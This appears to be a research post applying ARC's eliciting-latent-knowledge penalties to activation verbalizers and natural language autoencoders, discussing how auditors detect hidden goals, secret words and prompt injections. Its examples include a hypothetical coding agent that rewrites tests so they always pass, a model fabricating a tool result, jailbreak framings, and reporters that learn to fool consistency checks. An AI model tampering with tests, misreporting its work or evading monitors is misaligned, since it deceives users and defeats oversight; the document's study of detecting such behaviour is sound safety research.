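In ARC's pseudocode, the predictor samples its variables one after another, and the random numbers used for sampling determine all of their values. ARC gives the reporter these random numbers, the early footage and the actions, but not the variables' values. To get a value, the reporter has to run the predictor up to that variable. ARC counts the time this takes as the reporter's own, instead of keeping a record of what the reporter reads.

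### A robber who steals only if nobody will notice

ARC's counterexample relies on the reporter being able to stop early. If the predictor is very large, each further variable is expensive, so it pays to look for an argument that already settles the answer. Another robber shows how this goes wrong:

1. The robber tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond in place whatever happens.
2. He will take the diamond only if he can do it without leaving any clue.
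3. The predictor has now computed enough to show that no human will believe the diamond is gone, but not enough to show whether he takes it.
4. An honest reporter keeps paying for computation until the theft is settled. A bad reporter answers "safe" and stops.

The bad reporter stops when it can show *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that a human will think so. Let $T_{\text{true}}$ be the computation needed to settle the fact and $T_{\text{bel}}$ the computation needed to settle the human's belief. If the search for arguments costs little compared with running the predictor, then

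$$R(\text{bad}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(T_{\text{true}}, T_{\text{bel}})\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[T_{\text{true}}\big] = R(\text{trans}).$$

The bad reporter's penalty is never higher than the translator's, and it is lower on average if the belief settles first in even one training case. For example, the training data might include a robber who tampers with the camera and then gives up. The correct label there is "safe", so the shortcut lowers the penalty without raising the question-answering loss.

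### In a language model, the text comes first

No published experiment seems to have trained a verbalizer under this penalty, so we have to infer its effect from how transformers compute. An activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ depends only on lower layers and on tokens up to $t$. Computing it takes roughly $\ell \times t$ layer-steps, where a layer-step is one layer processing one token.

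ARC's penalty works poorly with this ordering. In the vault example, the human's evidence is the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. A language model's input text, however, exists before the first layer runs, so it is the most upstream variable. A preference for upstream variables therefore favors early layers, where a text inverter does best because the words are still easy to recover.

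The penalty on the verbalizer's own computation has the opposite effect. As an invented example, suppose the target has 32 layers and has read 50 tokens. The answer is present at layer 20 of the last token, and a verbalizer needs 8 layer-steps to read it there. Working the answer out from the text takes 10 layers for an easy question and 24 for a hard one.

| Strategy | Charge for the target's work | Verbalizer's own work | Total |
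|---|---|---|---|
| Read the target's answer | 1,000 | 8 | 1,008 |
| Use the text, easy question | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Use the text, hard question | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The penalty favors the text on easy questions and the target's answer on hard ones, so training must include hard questions, as it did with the plain time penalty.

A forward pass involves no random numbers (they come in only when the model picks its next word), so the closest equivalent to ARC's pseudocode is to give the verbalizer the input text and penalize it for every layer of the target it reruns. Verbalizer researchers do the reverse, withholding the text and supplying activations without penalty. Withholding the text makes inversion harder, but Li and colleagues showed with their inverter that nearly all of the text can be recovered from the activations of every token.

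ARC's original ordering does make sense for the last layers, which prepare the model's next word. If the target is about to state something it represents as false, a verbalizer that reads those layers may just repeat the false statement, much as ARC's human simulator relies on the doctored video. Discouraging the verbalizer from reading late layers would help prevent this but make text inversion easier. A sensible penalty would discourage reading both early and late layers, but it would require choosing which layers count as the middle.

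### No single layer works for everything

In the reward-model audit, an NLA near the midpoint revealed the concept linking the target's biases, but NLAs at two-thirds depth did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the midpoint NLA on nine prompts. Some were general ("What is your hidden goal?"), and others were meant to trigger a bias, such as a request for an omelette recipe. At the token that opens the assistant's turn, the NLA's descriptions mentioned reward-model bias more often as training went on, and sometimes named the Oxford study.

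The late layer was therefore the wrong place to look, as we would expect from ARC's penalty. But the arithmetic tests suggest the opposite, because probes found signs of Gemma's answer at the last layer but not at the earlier layer that its NLA read. An auditor who switched to the midpoint to find hidden motives would probably miss calculations that the target finishes later.

A rhyming experiment gave similar results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked models to finish a couplet about a carrot, which the models normally ended with "rabbit". They edited the NLA's description of the activation at the line break to be about a mouse, then converted the edited description back into an activation. In Claude Haiku 3.5, replacing the original activation with this one consistently produced "mouse" at a layer where earlier work had located the planning. In Claude Opus 4.6, the same replacement changed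 nothing, and a gentler version of the edit worked only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer in Opus, but it could also be spread across several tokens, or the reconstruction may capture it poorly.

Most current verbalizers read a layer chosen by convention. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the released NLAs for four open-weight models, and each NLA reads a single layer about two-thirds of the way up the model. Letting the verbalizer read several layers would avoid having to choose one, but would also give a text inverter more information.

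### Which tokens to read

Verbalizers also differ in how many positions they read. The oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* get one layer-18 activation for every input token. The verbalizer in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* gets only the last token's activation and does not receive the question.

Torrielli and colleagues measured how much an auditor's success rate falls when the auditor reads fewer positions. They generated 4.7 million NLA descriptions, one for every token of their transcripts, and had another model judge whether each description mentioned the threat under audit. The threats included prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in the input) and the secret words of Taboo models. On three of four datasets, reading the best 5% of positions kept about 96% of the success rate from reading all of them. Choosing positions by simple features of the chat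 format, such as who is speaking, usually worked better than choosing them by measurements of the model's attention or activations.

A small budget of positions doesn't necessarily favor honest reading, though. In one of the injection datasets, descriptions mentioned the threat 13 to 66 times more often at positions inside the injected text than elsewhere in the transcript. A text inverter would show the same pattern, because the injected text contains the threatening words.

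The Taboo results are better evidence. Torrielli and colleagues took twelve models, each fine-tuned to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow", and applied NLAs trained on the original models to them. On prompts that contained none of these words, the model's own word appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The prompts were the same for all three words, so the difference must come from the models.

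These rates also show the risk of fixing the positions in advance. If a secret is readable at 20% of positions, one random position reveals it 20% of the time, and eight independent ones reveal it $1 - 0.8^8 = 83\%$ of the time, but real positions aren't independent. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of 50 random tokens gave less evidence that Claude suspected a test than its own words did. Even descriptions of tokens right next to where Claude voiced its suspicion didn't mention it.

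### Answering through a short list of concepts

Of existing methods, the one in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to forcing the verbalizer to reuse the target's computation. The verbalizer has to answer from a short list of concepts that a separate encoder extracts from the target's activations. The verbalizer can't read the activations directly.

The encoder is a single linear layer with 32,768 concepts, each a direction in the activation space of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layer 15. For an activation $a$, it computes

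$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where TopK keeps the 16 strongest concepts and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small adapter, receives $a'$ in place of $a$ and then answers the question. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor the list to the answer.

Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder on web text, cut into passages of three 16-token segments. The target read the first two segments, the encoder compressed the target's activations from the second, and the decoder predicted the third. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. They kept only conversations where the target's answers to several questions agreed on that attribute. These labels record something about the target itself,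 unlike most verbalizer labels.

When the first stage of training used at least 36 million tokens, the decoder did about as well on held-out attributes (age and gender) as a verbalizer like Pan's that reads the full activations. It did poorly when a frozen sparse autoencoder replaced the jointly trained encoder. So the concepts have to suit the decoder, and they may not be the variables the target model uses. Huang and colleagues describe their linear directions as a useful compressed summary and don't claim to have found the true structure of the target's representations.

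The decoder's performance was mixed on harder tasks. It was asked what the assistant was thinking about during three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. On jailbreaks framed as a dream, the decoder recognized the harmful request 50% of the time, while every other method scored below 30%. On another kind, removing the 16-concept limit at test time more than tripled the decoder's score.

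Surprisingly, a decoder trained with the limit often beat the Pan-style verbalizer even after Huang and colleagues removed the limit, although both had the same training data and by then the same architecture. They suggest that training with the limit makes the decoder pick up finer-grained concepts. This is encouraging for ARC's general approach, since a restriction during training changed which solution the network found. But a higher score on jailbreaks doesn't show that the solution is honest, because the harmful request is in the prompt, which a text inverter could reconstruct.

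In their best test against inversion, they gave the target only the message "Hi." and added a vector for one of 58 concepts to its activations, so reconstructing the message would not help identify the concept. The decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than the Pan-style verbalizer or the target itself did.

#### How much text fits through

Sixteen concepts per token may sound like too few to carry the text, but the number of possible lists is enormous. Even ignoring how strongly each concept is active, the choice can carry

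$$\log_2 \binom{32{,}768}{16} \approx 196 \text{ bits}$$

per token. Llama has about 128,000 different tokens, so naming one takes 17 bits. The list has room for the current token eleven times over. Many of the concepts are also close to being word detectors, with descriptions such as the word "jeans" or "denim". A text inverter could work through this encoder, and the first training stage may even encourage it, since knowing the middle segment helps to predict the next one.

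An auditor can use the list to check an answer. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, a concept associated with legal contexts was among the most active. Huang and colleagues treat this as supporting evidence, but the concept may have been responding to punctuation. Its description begins with tokens like the full stop, and requests such as "Give me instructions to build a bomb." end with one.

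Another check is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and earlier work found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this mistake. When asked what the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases.

### Features for what other people believe

Even if the encoder worked perfectly and passed on only variables that the target uses, the verbalizer could still be a human simulator if one of those variables represents what a human believes.

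There is good evidence that language models have such variables. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B read stories about a character with a false belief. Linear probes on the models' attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, could separate the character's belief from what was true in the story. Steering the models along the probe directions changed their answers about beliefs, including on tasks outside the probes' training data. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that linear probes can also read other perspectives from attention heads in models that process both images and text.

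A verbalizer could exploit this without recovering any text. A target that gives a user misleading advice might represent both that the advice is bad and that the user will think it is good. In ordinary training conversations, the advice's quality and the user's opinion of it agree, so a verbalizer can learn to read either. If both are represented at the same layer and token, any penalty on layers, positions or number of concepts is the same for reading either one, so $R(\text{sim}) - R(\text{trans})$ is zero.

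Models currently represent other people's beliefs less reliably than the true state of a story, which favors the honest verbalizer. According to the same survey, representations of the true state are fairly stable, while those of a character's belief shift with changes in wording that shouldn't matter. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even a model with 70 million parameters can represent the true state accurately. A verbalizer that relied on the less stable representations of belief would probably make more mistakes on varied training questions and so have a higher question-answering loss. But both surveys report that representations of others' beliefs improve with model size and fine-tuning, so the honest verbalizer's advantage may shrink.

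The experiments used short stories about characters, but an auditor would be more worried about what the target expects its user to believe. Huang and colleagues' results show that Llama tracks facts about users, which is different from tracking what it expects them to believe.

### Charging for how much the verbalizer reads

Several entries to the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed penalizing a reporter for depending on too many of the predictor's activations. This can rank reporters in the opposite order from the downstream penalty. A reporter that reads one variable at the very end of the computation gets a large downstream penalty, while one that reads every input token gets no downstream penalty. Penalizing the number of activations gives the first reporter a very small penalty and the second a large one.

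Counting activations seems to suit verbalizers better, because Li and colleagues got poor results inverting a single activation into text, but many facts about the target model can be read from one. Some contest entries went further and trained a second model to reconstruct the observations from whatever the reporter had read, then penalized the reporter when the reconstruction succeeded. Li and colleagues' text inverter could serve as this second model for a verbalizer.

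ARC's counterexamples depend on whether the reporter or the developers choose the activations. If the reporter chooses them, it can select a small set that determines what a human will believe, as in the robber example. If the developers fix the set in advance, it may not contain the information an honest reporter needs, because a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of claims in whatever order it inferred them.

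Random selection seems to avoid both problems, since some random subsets might be enough for translation but not for simulation. Suppose each activation survives with probability one half, the translator needs 10 particular activations, and the simulator needs 4 others. Of the subsets that allow translation, 15 in 16 then rule out simulation. But text leaves copies of itself all over a transformer. If any of 100 separate groups of 4 would do for the simulator, the share that rules it out falls to

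$$\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{100} \approx 0.16\%.$$

Another group of entries proposed compressing the predictor's state so that the compressed state could answer many questions without revealing the observations. Huang and colleagues built something close to this. ARC's counterexample is a compressor that simulates a human and stores only what the human would conclude. It could outperform an honest compressor because it discards everything that means nothing to a human. ARC was unsure whether this compressor would be feasible to compute, and thought the proposal made it harder for a bad reporter to succeed.

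In Huang and colleagues' design, the linear encoder is too simple to simulate a person, so this counterexample works through the encoder only if the target has already computed what a human would conclude. The decoder isn't limited to linear operations, though, and could run its own simulation from concepts that reveal the text.

### Reading a variable and using it

A verbalizer that reads the right activation might still report something the target computes but doesn't use. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes facts that an activation determines from facts about the whole forward pass, such as what the model intends. Choosing a layer or a set of concepts helps only to identify what an activation contains. To find out how the target uses those contents, researchers have to change the activation and observe the effect.

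Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by asking Opus 4.6 for an odd number while telling it that even numbers earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number. They edited the NLA's descriptions to replace the reward with a penalty, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to Opus's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

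This shows that Opus uses the changed direction, but not how the NLA produced its description. The prompt contained the reward rule, so a text inverter could have copied it from there.

In a better test, researchers would look for the smallest change to an activation that flips the verbalizer's answer, make the same change inside the target, and rerun the later layers. Suppose the answer to "Does this program work?" flips from yes to no. If the target then goes back to fix the program, the verbalizer's answer was probably based on the target's own belief about the program. It was probably based on the target's representation of the user's belief if the target only starts predicting that the user will complain.

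One contest entry proposed training on something like this. It would make the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that alters one of the reporter's answers, recompute everything downstream, and have a human judge whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter checks an otherwise unimportant part of the predictor for signs of tampering. A tiny change there can encode "suppose the diamond were gone", and the reporter then answers as a simulated human would under that assumption.

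Checking the target's behavior instead of the verbalizer's other answers would catch this trick, because changing an unimportant part of the target wouldn't change its behavior. But this check may fail in the vault example. Once the robber controls the camera, the predicted video is the same whether or not the diamond is there, so changing the predictor's diamond variable may not change the video it predicts.

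### An agent that tampers with its own tests

ARC's counterexample applies to verbalizers with few changes. Suppose the target model is a coding agent that, early in its work, rewrites the tests so that they pass no matter what the program does. It will fix the actual bug only if the user seems likely to look beyond the tests. When it rewrites the tests, its activations already determine that the user will believe the program works, but whether the program does work is not determined until thousands of tokens later.

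If the penalty grows with each position the verbalizer reads, the verbalizer can read as far as the rewritten tests, answer "yes" and stop. This shortcut is never wrong in training, because every program in the training transcripts that passes its tests also works. The later activations contain the truth, but reading them would increase the penalty. If developers instead fix which layer and positions the verbalizer reads, the breaker can choose a target model that represents the user's belief and the truth side by side, and the penalty no longer separates the two reporters.

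I don't expect a simple preference for upstream activations to help with current models, and it could easily make text inversion worse. Limits on positions and concepts look more useful, provided they are tight enough to keep the text out. Huang and colleagues' limit is not tight enough, at least by the count of bits above. Developers could test this by training verbalizers on several layers and budgets, then comparing how often each one recovers a planted secret with how well a separate inverter rebuilds the text from the same activations. In the best setting, the verbalizer would recover the secret and the inverter would fail to rebuild the text, although a verbalizer that reads the user's belief would also pass this test.

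## Requiring consistent answers across questions and inputs

A verbalizer that reads the user's belief can be small and fast and use little of its input, so none of the penalties so far reliably prevents it. Its answers may still look inconsistent when many are compared, and ARC's next proposal penalizes this inconsistency.

Suppose two vaults have nearly identical actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in one and hard to see in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first is probably describing what a person could detect. People can notice this inconsistency without knowing what happened in the second vault.

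In ARC's pseudocode, the trainers choose a quantity $Q$, such as whether the diamond is safe, and collect the reporter's answers over many inputs. A person then judges how plausible the overall pattern is. The penalty is

$$R(r) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[D_H(Q, \hat p_r(Q))\big],$$

where $\hat p_r(Q)$ is the distribution of the reporter's answers and $D_H$ is the person's score for how implausible that distribution is.

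### Two explanations for a passing test

ARC's worked example is about correlations. This version replaces the vault with a coding agent and keeps ARC's percentages. The agent has to fix a bug. The tests pass if the fix works, or if something overwrites them with tests that always pass. In some sessions, the agent first rebuilds the project's cache, and the target model has learned that a rebuild overwrites the tests 49% of the time. A person reading the transcript sees the rebuild but thinks it is harmless, and puts the chance of overwritten tests at 1%. The person and the target model agree that the fix works 1% of the time, and that whether it works is independent of whether the tests are overwritten.

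In 10,000 sessions with a rebuild, the tests pass 4,951 times, although the person would have expected 199 passes. The direct translator reports what happened each time. When the tests pass, the human simulator gives the answer the person would infer. The two possible explanations are equally likely, so it gives each about half the time.

| What the reporter says happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
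|---|---|---|
| Overwritten tests only | 4,851 | 2,463 |
| Working fix only | 51 | 2,463 |
| Both | 49 | 25 |
| Neither | 5,049 | 5,049 |

The translator reports overwritten tests 4,900 times and a working fix 100 times. It reports both together 49 times, as expected if the events are independent. The simulator reports each event 2,488 times. If the events were independent, it would report both together about 619 times, but it does so only 25 times because either event alone is enough to explain the pass.

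ARC gives the simulator's overlap as 0.5%, which seems to be a mistake. The person expects both events in 0.01% of sessions and a pass in 1.99%, so both events occur in 0.5% of the sessions that pass. But only about half of all sessions actually pass, so the overlap across all sessions should be 0.25%. The correction slightly strengthens ARC's point.

The distortion depends on how badly the person misjudges the chance of a pass:

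$$\frac{P_{\text{sim}}(\text{both})}{P_{\text{sim}}(\text{overwritten})\,P_{\text{sim}}(\text{works})} = \frac{P_H(\text{pass})}{P_T(\text{pass})} = \frac{0.0199}{0.4951} \approx 0.04.$$

$P_H$ is the person's estimate and $P_T$ is the target's. A ratio of 1 means the answers are independent. If people overestimated the chance of a pass, the ratio would be above 1 and the simulator would report the two events together too often. The trainers therefore need to know whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance of a pass before deciding which correlation to penalize, but they can find out by counting passes.

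They also have to include sessions where the tests fail. Among passing sessions alone, even the translator's answers are negatively correlated, because every pass has at least one of the two causes.

In practice, the events may not be independent, because an agent might deliberately overwrite its tests only after its fix has failed. The translator's answers would then have a correlation of about −0.10, but the simulator's would be about −0.32, still much further from zero.

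### Learning to look consistent

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that learns to pass the checks. It starts with the human simulator's answers and looks for features like the cache rebuild. For each one, it works out which way people are wrong and changes its answers to remove the suspicious correlation, while still accounting for whether the tests passed.

In the coding example, the reporter could claim each event in 29% of sessions, independently of the other. It would then claim at least one event in about 50% of sessions, which matches the pass rate, and both in about 8%. The correlation disappears, but the reporter now claims about 2,900 working fixes when there are only 100.

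ARC suspects that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. The harder question is whether cheating takes less computation than translating. Most of the computation needed to cheat depends only on the human's model, which doesn't grow with the predictor, but finding where people are wrong seems to require running the predictor on many inputs.

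An intermediate model could avoid this. ARC imagines a human model of size $N$, an intermediate model of size $2N$ and a predictor of size $10^{12}N$. If the intermediate model is better than the human model, their disagreements are probably human errors. Consulting the intermediate model 1,000 times takes about $2{,}000N$ of compute. If an honest translator has to examine one in a million of the predictor's variables, it needs $10^6N$, or 500 times as much.

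Language models seem well suited to cheating in this way, because their training text contains many examples of people making mistakes and others correcting them, including bug reports about tests that passed when they shouldn't have. A verbalizer copied from the target doesn't need a separate intermediate model, since it starts with everything the target has learned about human error.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that mid-sized models can predict human judgments. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained to play the user in a conversation predicted ratings nearly as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model that the researchers only prompted. But predicting how much someone will like an answer is easier than predicting which facts they will get wrong.

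A verbalizer might not have to work out the human error when it answers, either. If cache rebuilds came up often enough in the checks, gradient descent could store the right adjustment in the weights, so the trainers would need a large supply of checks that the verbalizer hadn't seen.

ARC's main hope is that there are too many possible checks for the reporter to prepare for. The reporter processes one input at a time, without information about which others the trainers will compare it with. ARC likens this to a result in complexity theory that a weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two powerful provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. Honest answers might then be the easiest for the reporter to give. ARC describes its argument against this hope as far from watertight.

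### Rewording, negation and entailment

Nobody seems to have trained a verbalizer with ARC's penalty, but simpler consistency checks are easy to apply. A verbalizer should give the same answer when someone rewords the question. If it answers yes to a question, it should answer no to the negation. If its output states that the agent overwrote the tests, it should also state that the agent changed a file.

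A fluent text inverter already passes all of these consistency checks. A competent reader of the transcript has beliefs that fit together, so an inverter that answers like such a reader will be consistent too. An honest verbalizer might even do worse than the inverter if it can read some of the target's concepts more easily than others.

Current verbalizers often fail these checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the questions shifted their question-answering oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One pair of wordings was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second suggests an answer, so the effect of wording alone may be smaller.

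The oracles built on Qwen that answer "No" to nearly everything would fail a negation check, because they would deny both that a reply is sycophantic and that it is free of sycophancy. Bauer and colleagues found that a score based on how strongly the oracle leans towards "Yes" varies less with wording than the oracle's accuracy does. Some of the inconsistency is therefore a bias in how the oracle answers, and training on negated questions might remove it. This would make the oracle more useful, but it would help an inverter just as much.

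Training for consistency doesn't necessarily make answers more accurate. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Training reduced the number of cases in which rewording a question flipped the answer from 23 to 7 out of 158, but accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 82.3%. The training loss included terms for both correct answers and consistency.

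Entailment checks are also weak against vague answers, which rarely contradict anything. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes this point formally. If a description is true of an activation, so is everything it entails, down to "the model is processing text". A verbalizer could pass every check by saying only that. The paper proposes measuring informativeness as $-\log \mu(c)$, where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations that description $c$ is true of. With base-2 logarithms, a description that fits one activation in 1,000 scores about 10 bits, and one that fits every activation scores zero.

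*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* rewarded an NLA for claims that a judge could verify and penalized it for claims that the judge could show to be false. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. Adding it only for a final 50 steps after the usual 500 gave better results. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, although less sensitive to concepts that had been added to the activations. A consistency penalty would probably need similar limits, or an additional reward for being specific.

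### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have tried using logical consistency by itself to find what a model knows. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which trains a linear probe without any labels. For each question, they recorded the model's activations on a version with the answer "yes", $x^+$, and on a version with the answer "no", $x^-$. The probe gives each version a probability of being true, and its loss is

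$$\big[p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term encourages the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. The resulting probes often answered questions more accurately than the models did when prompted, which seemed promising for ELK. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still cites this work as evidence that models often contain knowledge before they reliably express it.

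Properties other than truth also behave this way. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can achieve zero loss using any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, whatever the right answers are.

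They also showed that this happens in practice. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the prompts, the probes often learned to report Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer. Such a probe is a very simple human simulator, and its answers are perfectly consistent.

Later work has largely gone back to using labels. The probes that recovered correct answers from quirky models learned from labelled examples, as did the verbalizers of Pan and Karvonen. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the target model to report what the first persona conceals. None of these methods relies on consistency alone to identify the truth.

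### Too many consistent interpretations

The proof about probes is one case of a more general problem. In logic, an interpretation specifies what each word in a set of sentences refers to. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. The objects in the interpretation can be almost anything if there are enough of them, and a large neural network has plenty of parts that could serve as those objects.

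Suppose the target model can be in 1,000 distinguishable states, and the training labels determine whether "the tests are intact" is true in 100 of them. The phrase could refer to any set of states that agrees with those labels, and there are $2^{900}$ such sets. If "not" means every state outside a set and "and" means the overlap of two sets, all $2^{900}$ meanings obey the rules of logic, so checking negation and entailment doesn't eliminate any of them.

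Most of these meanings are arbitrary, so a complexity penalty should eliminate them. More training data may also rule out a mapping that confuses diamonds with eggs, since the two rarely behave alike for long. But "the states in which a reader would think the tests are intact" is not an arbitrary set. It fits all the training labels, and a verbalizer that already models how people read can represent it easily.

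This objection applies even to a reporter that actually translates the target's states into words, because it may identify the right state every time and still use a wrong mapping from states to words.

ARC hoped to deal with this by asking why a reporter is consistent. A direct translator is consistent because the predictor's variables are related in the right way. For example, one neuron might represent the diamond being in the room at ten minutes, another might represent it being there at eleven minutes, and a large weight might connect them. A human simulator is consistent because it searches for a story that fits. If trainers could tell these two reasons apart, they could penalize the second. ARC was more excited about this idea than about its other approaches, but couldn't yet say exactly what a "reason" is or how to use one in training.

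### Agreement across tokens

Another check is whether a verbalizer gives the same answer at several positions in a transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims it made at the final token had also appeared at earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. As a rule of thumb, they already trust a specific claim more if several tokens' descriptions repeat it.

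The experiment covered only claims about the input text, though, because the researchers could verify only those. A text inverter would do well on this test. The text before one token is nearly the same as the text before the next, so an inverter that reads it correctly will keep making the same true claims. Recurrence helps identify invented details, but it doesn't show that the verbalizer is reading the target's beliefs.

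Recurrence has also led to the discovery of faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language when the user had written in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five such transcripts. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would later switch to, well before the switch, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, these mentions began before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected the training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

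Ordinary reading comprehension can't easily explain that result. The NLA could have learned the same false associations if it was initialized from a model trained on the same faulty data, but the training examples confirm that the explanation was useful.

Requiring agreement across tokens could also discard true answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that on Taboo, descriptions mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. The paper also tested cases where Qwen3-8B was given a clerical task with a broken tool and made up a result without admitting it. Descriptions were about equally likely to mention the fabrication at any point in the made-up passage. An agreement penalty would preserve mentions of the fabrication but suppress mentions of the secret word.

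Asking about a fixed event is a better test. If the coding agent overwrites its tests at step 10 and the user finds out at step 50, trainers can ask at both points whether the agent has overwritten them. A text inverter that doesn't notice the overwriting will answer no at step 10 and yes at step 50. If the target knew at step 10, an honest verbalizer will answer yes both times. The later discovery also gives trainers a label for the earlier activation, but this only works for tampering that someone eventually discovers.

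### Agreement across related inputs

Comparing different inputs is closer to the original proposal from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and a text inverter is less likely to pass this check without extra work. One entry to ARC's contest, by Sam Marks, used a series of robberies in which a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera. The screen goes up in one second in the first robbery, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames and the camera doesn't record it going up. The events barely change from one robbery to the next, but the human simulator suddenly stops reporting the theft. Marks proposed penalizing such sudden changes in the answer.

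It is difficult to decide which inputs count as similar. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" changes the internal state slightly but changes the facts it represents a lot. The honest answer should then change sharply, and a human simulator's answers could be smoother. The same problem could arise if trainers used the distance between a language model's activations to choose similar inputs.

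Other contest entries rewarded reporters whose answers varied more, because a direct translator can distinguish two worlds that produce the same footage. But a human simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose between stories that fit the footage. Its answers then vary just as much without being more accurate.

Bauer and colleagues' swap test has the same problem, because any change in the oracle's answer that made sense to the judge would do.

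Researchers can avoid this if they know which answer should change. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a test in which Qwen3-8B is given 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the square and run it again to see whether the answer changes. A judge then tries to determine from the NLA's description of the original run whether Qwen had followed the square.

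Scores on this test improved only during the first 100 steps of NLA training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. They cite another study in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, predicted this no better than a method that used only the transcript. If activations lack this information, penalizing wrong answers could train a verbalizer to guess better from the text. It would be safer to ask about each input separately and have the trainers compare the answers.

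### One alarming answer in an ensemble

Trainers could also require several verbalizers to agree, but this would favor text inverters, since two good readers of the same transcript will usually reach the same conclusion. Honest verbalizers might disagree because each has learned to read different parts of the target's state.

ARC therefore recommends training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering, even if the others don't. ARC argues that when a reporter does well in training but fails later, it is most likely because it answers as a person would, so an alarming answer that a person wouldn't have given is good evidence of a problem. This stops working if training rewards the reporters for giving alarming answers or for differing from one another.

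ARC's argument assumes that reporters rarely invent things, but verbalizers often do. If each of ten verbalizers raises a false alarm on 5% of transcripts, and their errors are independent, at least one will do so on

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test for evaluation awareness applied the same rule to 50 descriptions from each transcript. Its 4% rate on ordinary coding transcripts would correspond to a false alarm in fewer than one description in 1,000 if the descriptions were independent. They call the rule itself arbitrary.

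The rule can also work with repeated samples from one verbalizer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted a model's secret word as found if any of four samples mentioned it. The samples rarely mentioned wrong secret words, except for "book" and "song", which are common enough to turn up for many models. An alarm about something generic, such as "deception", would probably have the same problem.

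Agreement between samples is more useful for identifying answers a verbalizer has invented. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating how confident an oracle is about a secret word. For free-text answers, agreement across 20 samples gave the best-calibrated estimates. Asking the oracle to state its own confidence did not help.

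Auditors could combine the two rules by requiring most of a verbalizer's samples to agree before accepting its alarm, but not requiring any other verbalizer to confirm it. This would filter out many invented claims that change from sample to sample, without rejecting one honest verbalizer's alarm because nine text inverters didn't raise it.

The ensemble helps only if its members fail in different ways. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and verbalizers with the same training could easily share them. Building the verbalizers from different models might help. However, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports that a verbalizer built from a model other than the one it reads can do about as well on the general topic but usually does worse on specific facts. A disagreement about a fact might therefore come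 from a poor translation between the two models' activations.

Nobody seems to have measured how often separately trained verbalizers agree. The fabrication test with the broken tool suggests they may differ, since its scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers wouldn't use it to compare types of NLA. Random variation alone may produce some diversity among verbalizers, but it may also produce many of their errors.

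### Combining consistency with other penalties

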